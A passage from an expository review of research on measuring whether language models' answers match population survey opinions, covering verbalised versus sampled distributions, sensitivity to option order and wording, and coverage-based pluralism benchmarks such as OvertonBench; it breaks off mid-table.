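Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that this explains much of the apparent favouritism. They gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and shuffled the order of the options to cancel out the models' tendency to pick options in particular positions. Every model's answers were closer to a flat distribution, in which each option is equally likely, than to the answers of the country or any state. GPT-4 came closest to the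 population, but its answers were a better match than a flat distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

The census questions ask about facts such as sex and health insurance rather than opinions, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that models trained only on text best matched people who were poorer, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic. These groups also had the most evenly spread answers, while people over 65 and widowed people had the least evenly spread. A ranking of groups by raw score may therefore depend more on how evenly each group's answers are spread than on the model.

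### Which populations newer models match

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, had eight models state a distribution of answers to each of 144 World Values Survey questions, then scored the match with the OpinionQA formula. GPT-5 had the highest average score across countries, at 0.86. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States (0.90) and Chile (0.89) best, and Egypt and Myanmar (both 0.79) worst.

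Liu and colleagues also included a baseline, the average of all the human distributions. This average matched most countries, especially developing ones, better than DeepSeek-R1 did. The model matched the United States about as well as the average did, and it matched some other rich countries better. The model's raw score for Chile is among its highest, but the average matches Chile even better, so the high score mostly reflects how typical Chilean opinion is.

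A larger study of older, openly available models found a similar tilt towards rich countries. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, asked nine models to answer as members of 2,420 demographic groups in 59 countries. Match, measured as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, tended to be higher in countries with higher incomes, more internet use and better governance. GLM-4-9B had the best average match but was one of the less even models across countries. The standard deviation of its country scores was 4.9 percent of their mean, compared with 2.9 percent for the most even model.

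When told to answer as Iraqis, GLM-4-9B matched real Americans better than real Iraqis on more than half of the questions. Over 95 percent of Iraqis and about 60 percent of Americans trust their family completely, but the model predicted around 40 percent for both. Jian and colleagues suggest that American views dominate the training data. Part of this gap may also arise because near-unanimous answers are the hardest to match for any model that spreads its answers too evenly.

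Some errors go beyond evenness, because the model gets a country's majority answer wrong. Asked to choose between freedom and security, 70 percent of Americans chose freedom and 90 percent of Jordanians chose security. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, put 100 percent on freedom when answering as Jordanians in English, but put 79 percent on security when the prompt was in Arabic. Prompts in local languages usually helped, though not for every model. Telling a model how the same group had answered three related questions helped more consistently, and nearly halved GLM-4-9B's unevenness across countries.

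A model's country of origin is a poor guide to whose opinions it matches. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model on survey data from those three countries, and none matched its home country best. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, had its largest error on the Chinese data. It was also by far the smallest of the three, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of origin.

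The measured match also depends on how the prompt mentions the country. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models in 13 combinations of language and country. They measured the distance between the model's answers and each country's on a scale from 0 to 1, using Wasserstein distance for ordered questions and total variation distance for the rest. For GPT-5.4, the distance was 0.343 with no country named. It fell to 0.336 when they told the model that the user came from the country, 0.313 when they told it to answer as if it came from there, and 0.270 when they asked it how someone from there would answer. Asking for this prediction also gave the smallest distance for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, while for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the three ways of naming the country gave nearly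 the same distance.

The improvements were largest for religion and for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, whose opinions differ strongly from the models' default answers. They were small for Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's predictions for these three were worse than its default answers. Questions about trust in institutions remained difficult. The distances look large partly because each model gave a single answer to each question. In the four-option example above, even the best single answer, the third option, is 0.27 away from the population's answers.

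*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 predicted the answers of groups in recent opinion surveys with an average total variation distance of about 0.06. This was only slightly better than the 0.068 achieved by an ordinary statistical model based on demographics. A harder test is whether a model can predict how groups differ. The survey results contained 382 differences between groups that were too large to be sampling noise. In 14 to 20 percent of these cases, the Claude models predicted exactly the national figure for the group. When their predictions differed from the national figure, they were in the right direction 87 to 88 percent of the time.

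### Training on survey data

Developers can also train a model directly on survey results. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 questions and about 70,000 sets of answer shares, each showing how one US group answered one question. They trained four models to predict a named group's answer shares, then tested them on about 500 OpinionQA questions from polls outside the training data. They compared the distance between predicted and actual shares with two reference points. The upper one is the distance for a guess that gives every answer an equal share, and the lower one is the distance between the survey's respondents and a random resample of them.

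| Source of the predicted shares | Average Wasserstein distance |
| --- | --- |
| Flat guess | 0.178 |
| Llama 2 7B, best prompt | 0.173 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on SubPOP | 0.106 |
| Llama 3 70B, trained on SubPOP | 0.094 |
| Resampled respondents | 0.031 |

With prompting alone, the smaller model was hardly better than a flat guess. Training closed 47 percent of the gap between the best prompt and the resampled respondents for the smaller model, and 41 percent for the larger one. The gains were similar for all 22 groups in the training data, and almost as large for groups left out of it. They also carried over to the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

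A model could improve in this way by learning what Americans think in general, without learning how groups differ. To check for this, Suh and colleagues asked the model for one education group's answers and compared them with another group's. The distance grew as the groups' education levels moved apart, as it does between real people. The untrained model didn't show this pattern. More data would probably help, but slowly. They estimate that bringing one of the smaller models down to 0.07 would take 25 times as much data.

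Lowering a model's average error can shift its largest errors from one group to another. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained the Polish model Bielik-11B on survey answers from the five groups it matched worst. Its average error fell by 16.8 percent, and all five groups improved. The worst-matched groups were older Americans before the training and older Chinese people afterwards.

### What a perfect match can hide

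Errors in different groups can also cancel out completely in the overall result. In the earlier example from Wu and Bodhwani, a model swaps the answers of two equally sized groups, one that chooses an option 80 percent of the time and one that chooses it 20 percent of the time. The total variation distance is 0 overall but 0.6 within each group. Measuring groups separately reveals such errors only for the groups that researchers choose to measure.

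Averaging scores from separate questions also misses errors in how opinions go together. Suppose half of a population supports a religious role in government, and the same half thinks mothers of young children should stay at home. A model could match both shares exactly while treating the two opinions as unrelated. It would then predict that a quarter of the population holds the first view without the second, when nobody does.

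Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, compared how models' and people's answers to 193 World Values Survey questions vary together across ten groups. A model trained on posts from each group's online forums matched the share of people giving each answer to individual questions better than a model only told to answer as a member of the group. The model given only the instruction did slightly better on the relationships between answers to different questions, but neither came close to the human pattern.

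Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found an even sharper contrast. In one setting, a small Mistral model's average answers were about as close to Americans' as another Western country's are. But the correlations between its answers differed from the American ones by 1.62, on a measure where pairs of countries differ by 0.64 to 0.95. The model's answers were much more strongly correlated with each other than real people's are. This matters most to researchers who want to simulate survey respondents and less for a chatbot that answers one question at a time, although a user who asks several related questions could notice it.

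### Should a model match the shares at all?

Durmus and colleagues suggest that survey match matters partly because a widely used model that over-represents some opinions may promote dominant worldviews and make people's beliefs more alike. Among the hundred people, Model 1 gives everyone view A and never gives views B or C, while Model 2 gives all the views in proportion to their support.

Since no model can match every country at once, Liu and colleagues propose the average of all human distributions as the ideal target. This treats countries evenly, but where they disagree the average may represent none of them. On the question about freedom and security, 30 percent of Americans and 90 percent of Jordanians chose security. A model that averaged the two countries would assign security 60 percent, which is 0.3 away from both.

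Santurkar and colleagues, who devised the OpinionQA score, warn against treating it as a target. They worry that a model could repeat a population's harmful opinions, and that steering it well towards each group could deepen polarisation and create echo chambers. They therefore call their dataset a probe for finding groups that a model misrepresents, and "not a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". Wedgwood and colleagues also say that a closer match does not make a model morally or politically correct.

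A model that matches a population's answer frequencies can also serve individual users badly. Model 2 matches the hundred people perfectly but has the lowest average satisfaction of the three models, 0.46, because 54 percent of the time it gives a person a view they do not hold. The argument for matching is about all of a model's answers taken together, but each user sees only a few of them.

How much survey match matters depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks how Jordanians feel about security is asking for a fact about a population, and a model that gets the shares wrong has made a mistake. Someone who asks whether to report a colleague wants good reasons, and the share of people who would do so is at most one of them. Santurkar and colleagues point out that a refusal also expresses an opinion, so a developer cannot avoid the issue by having the model decline to answer. Any default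 will be closer to some groups' views than to others', and survey match, with suitable baselines, can help identify those groups.

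## Does a good survey match describe how the model behaves?

To measure survey match, a tester has to express a model's opinions as a share for each answer option, and there are three common ways to do this. The first uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next piece of text before it writes anything. If the options are lettered A to D, the tester can read off the probabilities of those letters, as the studies behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA did. The second is to count sampled answers, either by asking the question many times, which in the long run reproduces the same probabilities, or by asking for a list of many answers in one reply. The third is to have the model write down percentages, which is called a verbalised distribution.

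These readings can give the same model very different scores. Model 1 always gives view A to the hundred people in the earlier example. If someone asks it how the population divides and it correctly writes 60, 30 and 10 percent, its verbalised distribution has a total variation distance of 0 from the population's, but the distribution of its own answers is still 0.4 away.

### Describing a coin and tossing it

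Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, used a biased coin to demonstrate the problem. They told a model the chance of heads and asked it to simulate a toss. The probabilities it assigned to "H" and "T" were far from the chance they had given it. It came much closer when it wrote out 30 tosses in one reply or gave the chance as a number. The prompt contained the right answer, so missing information did not cause the error.

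They then asked five models to answer surveys as members of particular groups would. They used 100 questions from each of OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, and a new survey in which 346 annotators rated how likely they were to read books from a set of 235.

| Source of the shares | Average total variation distance |
| --- | --- |
| Verbalised distribution, Anthropic's Opus (the best result) | 0.226 |
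| Verbalised distribution, GPT-4 | 0.229 |
| List of 30 answers, GPT-4 | 0.278 |
| Flat guess | 0.363 |
| Raw probabilities, GPT-4 | 0.550 |

In 2024, a guess that ignored the question was closer to people's opinions than GPT-4's raw probabilities, which were concentrated on one or two options. Flattening these probabilities brought GPT-4's distance to 0.273, but only lowered Llama 3 70B's from 0.495 to 0.469. GPT-4's verbalised answers did better than crowdworkers who guessed how a group would answer, with an average distance of 0.204 against 0.250 on the OpinionQA and book questions. This is less impressive than it looks because, as Meister and colleagues point out, nobody would base a social survey on people's guesses about others.

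The raw probabilities of small models can still be less accurate than a flat guess. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) expresses accuracy as an equivalent number of real survey respondents. A flat guess is worth 4.4 respondents, while the raw probabilities of three small open models (OLMo-3-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B) are worth between 1.3 and 3.9.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) link the gap to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, and it answered A in all 200 trials. Raising the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) would not fix this, because a 70–30 split would need a temperature of about 17 for a typical difference between the top two options, and the highest available setting is 2.

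Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a description of a person and asked it the same survey question 50 times. For 57 percent of the combinations of person and question, the answer never changed. The pooled answers of 100 simulated people were an average distance of 0.46 from the real results, compared with 0.22 when the researchers asked the model once to state the distribution of answers.

They also tested successive versions of OLMo-2, a model whose developer publishes every stage of training. The average distance from a requested distribution was 0.236 before any assistant training. It rose to 0.321 after the model learned to imitate example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Further training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect on a related pair of models. One likely reason for the increase is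 that assistant training rewards the best answer to a request, and most requests do not call for a random draw.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models match people better when they verbalise a distribution of answers than when testers sample their answers, but models trained to imitate human behaviour tend to do better when sampled. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second on sampled answers and last on verbalised distributions.

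Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, tried to close the gap directly. Their training method draws a batch of answers and scores each one by the formula

reward = 2 × (target share of this answer − its share among the other answers in the batch)

If heads should come up 30 percent of the time but makes up 90 percent of the other answers, another heads scores −1.2 and a tails scores +1.2. A small Qwen model told that heads had a 0.5 percent chance gave heads 67.8 percent before training and 4.1 percent afterwards. On types of distribution absent from the training data, the typical error was still large after training, with a total variation distance 0.38 above what chance would produce.

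Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, found that the effects of training models on survey results carried over to new questions in the same domain, but to other topics only when they were related. The training could also make models worse at creative tasks.

### What models write about a group and how they answer for it

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) measured how often a model's verbalised distribution over survey answers conflicts with its raw probabilities. Their earlier comparison of models with global opinion used only verbalised distributions. This time they put World Values Survey questions to three open models, steered them to answer as people from 66 countries and regions, and recorded both measures. On average, for 37 percent of the questions, the option with the largest verbalised share was not the one the model would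 choose.

The verbalised distributions matched the countries better by the OpinionQA formula, scoring 0.84 to 0.88 against 0.77 to 0.80 for the raw probabilities. But they were no better at identifying a country's most popular answer. They scored higher because they spread probability across the options more realistically. On a scale from 0 (everything on one option) to 1 (equal across all options), real opinion averages 0.77. Without steering, the verbalised distributions averaged 0.83 to 0.87, a little too flat, while the raw probabilities averaged 0.17 to 0.51, far too concentrated.

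As in the census study, flat answers can inflate a model's match with evenly split populations. Without steering, Mongolia was OLMo-3.1-32B's second-best match among the 66 countries, although the model saw almost no Mongolian text in training. Scoring a flat guess on the same countries shows why.

| Country | OLMo's verbalised score | Flat guess's score | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 0.092 |
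| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 0.025 |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 0.017 |

The model scores almost the same for the United States and Mongolia, but it improves on a flat guess nearly four times as much for the United States. Its improvement for Mongolia is closer to its improvement for Myanmar, which ranks near the bottom.

Liu and colleagues propose combining the two readings:

mixture = w × raw probabilities + (1 − w) × verbalised distribution

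The weight w, between 0 and 1, applies to the raw probabilities, and the rest goes to the verbalised shares. One illustration asks how important family is in a person's life. The raw probabilities of the four options are 21, 65, 10 and 4 percent, so the model chooses the second. The verbalised shares are 40, 35, 15 and 10 percent, so the first option leads. With w at 0.2, the mixture is about 36, 41, 14 and 9 percent. The second option now leads, as in the model's own answers, and the distribution is still fairly spread out.

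They choose w to minimise the distance between the mixture and the verbalised distribution, plus a penalty that applies whenever the model's top answer falls behind another option. A larger penalty makes the mixture agree more often with the model's choice, but usually moves it further from human opinion. Across six models and three survey datasets, agreement on the top answer rose from 71.6 to 95.6 percent, while the average total variation distance from people's answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338. To select the penalty, they gave equal weight to a percentage point of agreement and a percentage point of distance, but someone with another purpose could weight them differently.

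With the mixture, Mongolia fell from second to tenth for OLMo, and by an average of 11 places across the six models. As an outside check, Liu and colleagues compared the scores with each model's accuracy on questions about everyday life in 11 of the countries. In 10 of 12 tests, scores from the mixture correlated better with accuracy than scores from the verbalised distribution. This is only indirect support, because a model can answer questions about a country's food and festivals accurately without its answers matching the opinions of people there.

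The mixture is also a calculation the tester makes afterwards, and no user receives an answer drawn from it. It is mainly useful as a warning that a high verbalised score may describe answers the model would not give. Even the raw probabilities describe only which letter a model picks in a multiple-choice question, and that choice can change with the question's layout.

### Order, wording and the missing neutral option

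In the census study, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the options because every model was biased towards or against the letter A. They measured this bias as the chance that a model picks A minus the chance that it would pick A if letters made no difference. Models with a few billion parameters or fewer often chose almost entirely by letter. GPT-2 could seem to represent a population with far too many women or far too many men, depending on which sex was listed first. Most of the apparent differences between models disappeared after shuffling.

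*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined three assumptions behind claims that a model matches a particular culture. The study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

The first assumption is that the match is stable. Khan and colleagues gave the models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, reversed the order of the answer scale, and asked for either a number or the full text of an option. These changes often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the comparison, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The layout of the questions could therefore produce a difference as large as one between two countries. The study did not test how much the same changes would move people's answers.

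They found similar effects in a simulated hiring task, in which models judged pairs of cover letters with contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking the models for reasons before the rating strongly affected their preferences between long-term and short-term outlooks (effect size 0.77) but had almost no effect on their attitudes to hierarchy (0.015). Changing the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach also shifted several preferences.

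The second assumption is that a match on some issues predicts a match on others. Khan and colleagues used a 24-question survey that describes 65 countries on six cultural dimensions. They sorted the countries into clusters using all six dimensions, then repeated the sorting with every smaller set. With only one or two dimensions, the clusters matched the originals little better than chance. Agreement rose above 0.8, where 1 means identical clusters, only when they included most of the dimensions. Real survey data showed the same pattern, so the problem lies in inferring a culture from a few issues, whether the answers come from people or models. Each model answered for only 13 of the countries, so it is also hard to separate differences between countries from differences between models.

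The third assumption is that prompts can steer a model to a country's opinions. Khan and colleagues measured the distance between models' answers and those of real populations, then divided it by the average distance between the populations themselves. The ratio was 6.14 with a prompt from earlier research and 1.94 with a prompt optimised on half of the questions. Even with the better prompt, steered models matched a population less closely than another country's people did on average. This may partly be because a single answer from a model is more extreme than the combined answers of a country. Newer studies that ask models to state the distribution of a population's answers, and score that distribution, report much closer matches.

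Khan and colleagues also show that a model's apparent preferences can depend on whether the survey offers a neutral option. An earlier study by Mazeika and colleagues had made models choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that GPT-4o valued some nationalities' lives above others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries with two sets of options. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a fifth, neutral option, it chose "no preference" every time, and all the countries scored exactly 0.50. The model might still treat people unequally in practice, because a neutral reply may be a habit from training that disappears in a real decision.

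Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found the same dependence in the Political Compass Test. The test asks people to agree or disagree with 62 statements and offers no neutral choice. Of 12 earlier studies that gave it to language models, 10 used prompts that forced a choice. Without such a prompt, four of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested never picked an option, and even the most compliant model gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the statements. When the prompt added that the user would lose their job unless the model chose an option, some models chose one and others stopped answering.

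Small changes in wording also changed the models' answers. In tests of GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model, each model's position shifted across ten versions of the question, such as one asking for a "view" instead of an "opinion", by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. Across these versions, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 14.

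### From multiple choice to written text

People seldom ask chatbots to fill in questionnaires, so Röttger and colleagues asked the same two models to write blog posts, opinion pieces and other texts that took a clear stance on each statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in its writing. Mistral did the same on 23 statements, and neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement.

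A shift in one direction suggests that the format encourages agreement. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) offers some support for this, finding that models distinguish less sharply than people do between a statement and its reverse. The written answers weren't stable either, as GPT-3.5 took both sides on 13 statements and Mistral on 10, depending on the type of text. Both models date from 2023, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems.

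Later studies have compared short answers with longer text across more models:

- *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) inferred the values of five small open models from short reactions and from long answers. The two were only weakly correlated. So were the values in long answers that contained different numbers of arguments.
- Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, used 5,144 situations to compare how models rate values, how they choose when values conflict, and what they write unprompted. Ratings carried over best to the choices, and less well to the writing.
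- Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked models about habits such as refusing too readily, then had 151 people rate 2,500 samples of their writing. The average correlation between the two was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wordiness was a partial exception, at 0.40.

These studies test whether a model's survey answers carry over to its writing, rather than whether its match to a population does. They still weaken the case for using survey match to predict behavior, because a match in multiple-choice answers can hardly carry over if the answers themselves do not. The weak correlation between different kinds of long answer is a deeper problem, because it suggests that some models have no single set of values that a better questionnaire could find, and that a tester has to decide which setting matters.

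Some researchers have replaced the questionnaire. *IssueBench* (2025) combines 3,916 templates, drawn from writing requests in real chatbot conversations, with 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, to make about 2.5 million prompts. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) records how models respond to politicians' social media posts. Both are closer to ordinary use, but they measure a model's own stance. A tester who wants to know whose opinions the model matches still needs comparable data from people.

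### What a defender can reply

When a user asks how Jordanians would answer a question, for example, the verbalised distribution is the behaviour that matters. But a researcher simulating individual respondents needs sampled answers. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) therefore recommends testing the specific procedure that produces the answers, rather than the model in general.

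Open-ended tests also have problems. Meister and colleagues defend fixed options because models often refuse to write about controversial subjects, nobody has settled how users typically ask for opinions, and scoring long answers is expensive and prone to bias. In Contreras's study, for example, models' descriptions of themselves on one trait, responsiveness, agreed much better with AI judges (a correlation of 0.53) than with human raters (0.18), so automatic scoring could make self-descriptions look more accurate than they are.

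A broad conclusion can also hold when the details are unstable. Both models in the Political Compass experiment stayed in the left-wing libertarian quarter of the chart across all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research that found models leaning in the same direction across different political tests, and argues that fixed options make it practical to collect millions of answers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) presents its survey measure as a description of models' answers under controlled conditions.

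Some evidence suggests that values measured by questionnaires are connected to choices. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) prompted models to hold particular values, then gave them five questionnaires about behaviour, including one on donations to charity. In most settings, the links between values and choices resembled those in people. But the choices were also questionnaire answers, so the result does not establish what the models would write in conversation.

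These replies make a reasonable case for using surveys to find a model's general political lean or to test its predictions about a group. They give much weaker support for ranking 66 countries, because only a few hundredths of a point separate second place from the middle, and changing the layout can affect the score more than changing the country.

Several controls would make such rankings more reliable. Testers can shuffle the options, reword each question and include a neutral choice, then report how much the results vary. They can also score a flat guess for each country, which exposes cases like Mongolia's. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting how often the verbalised and actual top answers agree. Libovický recommends letting models reason before they answer, collecting dozens of samples and using several measures of distance. Khan and colleagues found that reasoning can change a model's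 preferences, so it is safer to test with and without it.

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) adapts a more general approach from psychology, which treats any observed difference as the sum of a real trait, an effect of the test method and random error. Measuring the same trait by several methods helps to separate the trait from the effect of the method. Khan and colleagues add that researchers should register their plans in advance, so that they cannot pick the format that gives the most interesting result.

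Such controls improve the measurement of multiple-choice answers, but some answers don't fit the format. Röttger and colleagues examined 100 replies in which models had declined to pick an option, and 63 of them gave arguments for both sides. Like Model 3's answers, those replies have no survey score unless a tester forces a choice. But a person with a difficult question about values may find them more useful than any single option.

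## How do researchers measure whether an answer covers the views people hold?

An answer that sets out several positions has no survey score, but researchers can still ask how many of a population's views it represents. This share is the answer's coverage. Wu and Bodhwani pair it with a second fraction, the validity of views, which is the share of the views in the answer that people in the population hold:

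coverage = number of views in both the answer and the population / number of views in the population

validity = number of views in both the answer and the population / number of views in the answer

Suppose that people hold views A, B and C, and nobody holds D, E or F.

| Views in the answer | Coverage | Validity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1/3 | 1 |
| A, B, D | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A, B, C, D, E, F | 1 | 1/2 |
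| A, B, C | 1 | 1 |

A tester who wants answers that are broad and grounded in real opinion needs to measure both coverage and validity. A model could reach full coverage by listing every position it can generate, including ones that nobody holds, or full validity by giving only one popular view.

Both also require a list of the population's views and a rule for deciding when two wordings express the same view. Wu and Bodhwani recommend merging paraphrases before counting. If an answer states view A in three ways and view D once, its validity is 3/4 before merging and 1/2 after.

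The list of views can be much longer than any single answer. *DOCKET* (2026) compares AI-written comments on proposed US regulations with comments that people submitted. About 12 real comments on a proposal contain some 80 ways of framing the issue, many of them near duplicates, while one comment by GPT-5 mini contains about 15. Unless the near duplicates are merged, the model's comment can cover at most 15 of the 80, or 19 percent, even if each of its framings matches a different real one. A score can therefore be low simply because one comment is shorter than 12 combined.

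### Asking the people who hold each view

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, avoid some of these problems by letting people judge whether an answer represents their own view. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions. Fifteen are about US politics, such as gun control and tariffs, and 45 come from PRISM and deal with everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. The researchers recruited 1,208 people to match the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The study then had five steps:

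1. Each person received three of the questions and wrote a short statement of their own view on each.
2. They read answers from eight models to each question and rated how far each answer represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.
4. For each question, an algorithm sorted people with similar votes into opinion clusters, choosing the number of clusters that separated the votes best. Each cluster stands for one view.
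5. A model's answer covered a view if the people in that cluster gave it an average rating of at least 4.

The clusters come from people's votes, so the method doesn't need to assume that people of the same age or party think alike. A model's score is its average coverage over the questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a weighted version, in which each view counts in proportion to the number of people who hold it:

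coverage of an answer = number of clusters covered / number of clusters

weighted coverage of an answer = number of people in the covered clusters / number of people who answered the question

On gun control, the votes produced six clusters, and OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them. One contained about 61 percent of participants, who wanted stricter laws. The other contained about 5 percent, who accepted some regulation while affirming the right to bear arms. The model's coverage was 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage was 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the clusters.

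The table gives the results for all 60 questions, after a statistical adjustment for how difficult each question was.

| Answers scored | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 |
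| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 |
| Best of all eight models for each view | 0.687 | 0.768 |
| Hypothetical: one view per question | 0.169 | 0.524 (the largest view) |

On average, each model covered about two views in five. Most of the differences between models were too small to be reliable. On plain coverage, only Gemma differed clearly from the average, scoring lower. Almost a third of the views were not covered by any of the eight models.

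The ranking of models by coverage also depends on the subject, which a single overall ranking would hide. On the political questions, o4-mini had the highest coverage (0.358) and DeepSeek V3 the lowest (0.219). On the PRISM questions, DeepSeek V3 came first (0.492) and o4-mini second to last (0.395).

### Small clusters and a high bar

The last row of the table shows an imaginary model that covers only the largest view on each question. Its weighted coverage would be 0.524, and surprisingly, every real model except DeepSeek V3 scored lower. Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that models often fail to cover the majority's view. They suggest that people who share a view may still disagree about whether an answer represents it, which makes it harder for a large cluster to reach an average of 4.

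The comparison favors the imaginary model because it assumes that an answer giving only the most common view would satisfy the people who hold it. A real answer of that kind might also average 3.8 and receive no credit. The result therefore does not mean that models would score higher by giving only the most common view.

Some clusters are also very small. About 60 people answered each question, and the algorithm found 17 clusters on defunding the police and 19 on firing government workers, so the average cluster on those questions has three or four members. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of eight clusters, but its weighted coverage was 0.068, or about four people out of 60, so each of those clusters was probably one person. DeepSeek V3 covered six of the eight clusters, and those six contained 90 percent of the participants.

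Very small clusters make plain coverage noisy. A one-person cluster counts as covered whenever that person gives a 4 or a 5, while the average of 35 people stays close to the group's typical rating. If most people would rate an answer at about 3.7, many one-person clusters will pass but the large ones will not. Noise probably also inflates the pooled score in the table, because each cluster has eight chances to pass by luck. Weighted coverage depends less on tiny clusters, but it can be high even if an answer leaves out every minority.

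The clusters appear to reflect real differences of opinion. People agreed with 85 percent of the statements written by others in their cluster and disagreed with 6 percent. They agreed with 49 percent of the statements from other clusters and disagreed with 38 percent. The algorithm formed the clusters from these same votes, which accounts for some of the contrast. The 49 percent agreement suggests that people in different clusters often share views.

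The choice of 4 as the threshold also affects the rankings. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues repeated the analysis with thresholds from 3.6 to 3.9, the top three models stayed the same, but about five of the 28 pairs of models typically changed order (a Kendall's tau of 0.64 with the original ranking). They consider the rankings robust. The correlation was higher within each set of questions, at 0.84 for the political questions and 0.93 for the PRISM questions.

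A larger change in the threshold could reverse a ranking. A view counts as covered when the average satisfaction of the people who hold it reaches the threshold. In the three-model example, Model 3 gives everyone a satisfaction of 0.6, so it covers all three views at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.75.

| Model | Coverage at 0.5 | Coverage at 0.75 | Weighted coverage at 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
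| Model 1 (always view A) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.60 |
| Model 2 (one view at random) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.46 on average |
| Model 3 (all three views) | 3/3 | 0/3 | 0 |

The benchmark's threshold is a rating of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is three quarters of the way up and so corresponds to 0.75. A satisfaction of 0.6 corresponds to a rating of 3.4, below every threshold that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried. Real participants, however, rated how well an answer represented their view, not how satisfied they were with it. Someone could give Model 3 a 5 for representation and still wish that it had taken their side. But if people mark an answer down for including views they reject, a high threshold will penalise the answers that a coverage measure is supposed to reward.

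OvertonBench also doesn't measure validity, so a model that adds views nobody holds loses points only if the additions make participants feel less well represented.

### Can an AI judge replace the participants?

Collecting 28,992 ratings each time a developer changes a model would be slow and expensive. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore tested whether an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could predict the ratings on the 15 political questions. They gave the judge a participant's written view and ratings of other models' answers to the same question, and it predicted how that participant would rate a new answer.

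The judge's predictions of a person's ratings were off by 0.66 points on average. Using the average of the same person's other seven ratings as the prediction gave an error of 0.70, so the judge added little beyond those ratings. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the scores models got from the judge and those they got from people, and they describe the automated benchmark as a practical proxy for human ratings.

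The figure of 0.88 is the average of eight correlations, one for each model. For each correlation, the researchers replaced one model's human ratings with the judge's predictions, kept the human ratings of the other seven, and compared the new ranking with the original. Because seven of the eight models have the same human ratings in both rankings, the correlation will be high even if the judge is poor.

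A more direct test is to compare the ranking by people with the ranking by the judge. Poole-Dayan and colleagues publish both sets of scores:

| Model | Score from people | Rank | Score from judge | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 1 | 0.299 | 2 |
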